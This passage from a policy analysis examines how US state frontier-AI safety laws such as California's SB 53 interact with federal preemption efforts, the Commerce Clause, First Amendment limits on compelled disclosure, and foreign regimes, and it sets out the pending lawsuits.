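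As introduced, however, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing incident-reporting duties, so the recognition clauses would have little effect. They would be more useful under Trahan's November revision, which leaves stricter state laws in force. A developer could then send one report to the federal government and declare to each state that it was relying on that report. Morrison Foerster also thinks the clauses make a court less likely to find that a federal law displaces a state law without expressly saying so, because they show how the two laws can work together.

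States could share reports without waiting for Congress. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Sharing would let a state with few experts see what New York had received. It wouldn't reduce a developer's paperwork unless the other states also agreed to accept the New York filing in place of a separate one. Each state that holds a copy would also add to the risk of theft.

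### Do firms meet the strictest rule everywhere?

A developer can easily write a different document for each regulator, but training a different model for each would be expensive, and it can't practically vary the security of a model's weights by jurisdiction. If a strict rule in one place changes how a developer tests, secures or monitors a model, people elsewhere will therefore usually benefit too. The developer has no similar reason to file an EU-style report in a state that doesn't require one.

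So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for California, xAI's plan there is minimal, and Meta has refused to sign the EU code. These companies are therefore not adopting the most demanding paperwork everywhere.

CSIS finds that the various laws and company policies have grown more alike, but it doubts that this is because Europe has exported its rules, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". It attributes the similarity to the same companies, researchers and campaigners working on all of them at about the same time. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead work on the EU code and co-wrote the California report that preceded SB 53. If CSIS is right, the similarity is weaker evidence that one strict government can set the rule for everyone, because the companies had already accepted much of what each law contains.

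Schruers warns that some services could leave a state where compliance is too hard. A large developer is unlikely to give up California or the EU just to avoid reporting incidents, but it might delay releasing a model there under a much stricter rule, such as one that let officials block the release.

Other governments still take very different approaches, as in South Korea and the United Kingdom. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California, and a system must also meet other conditions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The United Kingdom has no law that requires developers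 to publish and follow a safety plan. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' agreement. Neither country adds much to the burden of a developer that already complies in Europe and America. Korean officials could use the plans published in California to check what a company had told the ministry.

### Can an executive order displace a state law?

The US Constitution places itself, Acts of Congress and treaties above state law. An executive order can override a state statute only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president the necessary power. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order because neither had given him the power to do so.

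President Trump's order of December 2025 works indirectly, through lawsuits and the threat to withhold broadband money from states. A state that lost this money could argue in court that Congress never made the funding depend on the state's AI laws. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) concludes that the order hasn't displaced the states' approach.

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to invite comments on a draft policy statement about state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

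A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a binding regulation if Congress has authorized it to write one. A policy statement carries much less weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared in the introduction to a regulation that its approval of a drug's label blocked state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court refused to defer to that view, partly because the agency had never asked for comments on it. The FTC has asked for comments, which helps its case a little, but it still has to show that a company can't comply with a particular state law without breaking or undermining a federal one.

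It would be difficult to show that SB 53 conflicts with federal law. The main federal law that the FTC enforces against AI companies bans deception, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about safety, so a company can obey both by telling the truth.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

Courts also limit how far a state can burden trade with other states, even when Congress hasn't legislated. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost.

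The pork producers did not claim that California favoured its own farmers. They argued first that a state can't pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The producers also relied on an older test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost on that argument too, but the justices disagreed about why. Six accepted that courts may sometimes weigh burdens against benefits, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of those five, Justice Barrett, still voted against them because she thought judges couldn't weigh the producers' financial costs against California's moral aims.

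SB 53 treats a Texas developer the same as a San Francisco one, and its purpose is to prevent disasters that could kill Californians. A developer challenging the law would therefore probably need to rely on the weighing test, and the lack of good figures on compliance costs would hurt its case. The pork producers estimated that California's rule would raise production costs by about 9 per cent, but still lost. In the invented example above, Fennimore's extra filings cost at most half a per cent of its revenue.

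State duties on internal use are more open to legal challenge. If Fennimore's engineers in California use a model that the company never offers to anyone in Illinois, Illinois has a weak claim to regulate that use. *Ross* left room for challenges to a law that directly regulates activity with no connection to the state. New York's registration rule partly avoids this problem because it is tied to developing, deploying or operating a model in New York. A state would have a much weaker legal case for ordering a company to stop training a model in another state than for asking for a copy of its safety plan.

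Some scholars would restrict the states further. Frazier, who testified to the House Judiciary Committee on constitutional authority over AI, argued that the Constitution's founding principles settle who may regulate it, even if courts' muddled Commerce Clause rulings make the question seem open. However, a court would have to start from *Ross* unless the Supreme Court departed from that decision.

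### Can a state make a company publish its views on risk?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Courts apply a much stricter test to laws that force a company to express an opinion.

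The law can more easily require the factual parts of a safety plan, such as a model's release date and whether outsiders tested it. Explaining which risks are serious enough to need safeguards is closer to giving an opinion. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against similar requirements. It held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the state probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a duty to assess the risk that online services would expose children to harmful content.

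An AI company could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions on a controversial subject. California would answer that both cases were about which lawful speech a website carries, whereas SB 53 requires a company to explain how it stops its own product from helping someone make a nerve agent. This answer looks stronger for cyberattacks and theft of model weights than for risks from a model's text, because a developer could say that the text is also speech. The state can also argue that companies published such plans voluntarily before the law required them, so the law changes little about what they say.

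If a court struck down the duty to publish a plan under the First Amendment, it might still uphold the duty to report incidents, because those reports are mostly factual. The duty to follow the plan regulates conduct rather than speech, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that no longer had to write one. Federal appeals courts in different regions could also disagree, so New York's publication duty might survive while California's was struck down. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a federal publication duty would face the same objection.

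xAI has made a related argument in court. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing training data, claiming that it exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. A final ruling there would be a useful guide to how judges might treat SB 53, although a summary of training data is closer to a plain fact than a judgement about catastrophic risk.

### The lawsuits so far

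xAI and the Justice Department also both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems that help to make important decisions about people. Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports.

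By late November 2026, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling on whether federal law displaces a state AI law. Federal pressure may still have affected what states did. Utah's safety bill died after the White House sent a hostile letter, without any lawsuit. Colorado's legislators had a reason to change their law before a judge could rule on it, though they may have wanted to change it anyway. Sponsors in smaller states may be more cautious than the courts would require, since defending a law costs money even if the state wins.

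### What would settle the point

Answering the legal question requires a court ruling on one of the three frontier laws. The most useful case would challenge the duty to publish a plan and the rules on internal use separately, so that a judge who found one unlawful could leave the other in force. A ruling against Colorado's old law would have been less informative, because that law covered different companies and imposed different duties on them.

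The practical question could be answered sooner. The next time a serious incident triggers reports in California, New York and the European Union, officials could compare the reports and the hours the company spent on the second and third. Developers could also publish those hours. If the later reports mostly repeat the first, the complaint about a patchwork of laws is about duplicate paperwork, and states could address much of it by agreeing on a common form.
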